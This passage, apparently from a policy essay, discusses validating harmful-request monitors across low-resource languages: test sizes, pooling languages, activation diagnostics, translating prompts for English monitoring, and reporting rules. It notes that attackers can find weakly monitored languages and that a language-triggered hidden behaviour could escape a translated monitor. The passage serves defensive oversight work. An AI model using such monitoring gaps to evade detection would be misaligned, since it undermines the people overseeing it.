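The most obvious objection is that this requires too much data and labour. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) notes that labelled data is not available at scale for most African languages. If writing and checking a prompt takes five minutes, the 34,400 harmful prompts in the 50-language example would take nearly 2,900 hours, and the harmless prompts would add to that. There are also roughly 7,000 living languages, and no developer will test them all this way.

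Most of these languages do not need the full test. A developer could use 1,000 harmful prompts in each of its ten most important languages, 100 in each of the next 40, and 30 in each of another 100. That is 17,000 prompts for 150 languages, about half as many as it would take to certify a 1% miss rate in 50 languages. The smaller tests would find only large failures, but those are the most urgent to fix. Developers could also test their monitors on a shared set of prompts, as long as nobody trains on it.

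Pooling similar languages, for example by testing several Bantu languages together, would further reduce the work of validation. But a monitor could work in Swahili and fail in Zulu, and the average accuracy wouldn't show it. The model also matters. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, examples from one low-resource language usually worked for others on Gemma, but much less reliably on Llama. Pooling is therefore safer for choosing a provisional threshold than for reporting accuracy.

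Measures of a model's activations could help developers decide where to test next. Oppong and colleagues measured how much of the English harm signal remains in another language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar suggest that the overlap between safety features and language features could help predict when safety measures will transfer. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* compares the average activation on harmful prompts in English with the average in another language. This comparison needs no harmless prompts, but it cannot distinguish a weaker harm signal (a change in g_L·v_L in the equation h = m_L + y·g_L·v_L + e) from the ordinary difference between two languages (a change in m_L).

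None of these measures can replace a test on labelled prompts. A language can retain very little of the English signal by Oppong and colleagues' measure and still be easy to monitor, as in the earlier two-number example. Oppong and colleagues present their measures as a diagnosis, and using them as a release check would first require evidence that they predict detection rates.

### Translating prompts before monitoring

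Another objection is that a bad translation can make a good monitor look bad, or hide a failure by removing the harmful meaning. Native speakers are the best remedy. Where there are too few, a developer could translate each user's prompt into English and monitor the translation, which would avoid the need for local probes.

This would work only as well as the translation. If the translation keeps the harmful meaning in 85% of requests, and the English monitor catches 90% of those and none of the rest, the combined detection rate is about 77%. That would be a large improvement on 40%. But the languages with the weakest monitors also tend to have the weakest translation. In Balani and Panda's back-translation test, where 100 is a perfect match with the original, Spanish scored 76.6 and Amharic 55.5. Developers would therefore have to validate the translator and the monitor together in each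 language.

Translation also changes what the monitor can detect, because the monitor would read activations from a separate run on the English text while the model answers the original Amharic prompt. It could still detect a harmful request, but it might miss something that happens only when the model works in Amharic, such as a hidden behaviour triggered by that language.

### Minimum standards and withdrawn languages

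A legal minimum could also lead companies to drop languages. A company whose monitor detects 60% of harmful requests in Yoruba might find it cheaper to stop supporting the language than to improve the monitor. Yoruba speakers would lose a useful service, and the risk might remain, because the model would still understand Yoruba unless the company blocked it. Nobody has measured how likely companies are to respond this way, but the languages with the fewest paying users would be the easiest to drop, and many of them are low-resource.

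Requiring companies to report their monitors' accuracy would carry less of this risk than requiring a minimum accuracy. A company could keep offering Yoruba while stating that it had not validated its monitor in that language, or that the monitor's detection rate was lower than usual. It could also send more Yoruba conversations to a second check, or limit the most dangerous uses. A minimum might then apply only where a failure could do the most damage, such as with requests about biological weapons.

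To avoid helping attackers, developers could publish only the list of languages they have validated and the size of each test, and give the detection rates to a regulator or an independent auditor. The public list would still show which languages nobody has checked, but attackers can already find weak languages by trying them. A hospital choosing a model for Hausa-speaking patients has no comparable way to find them.
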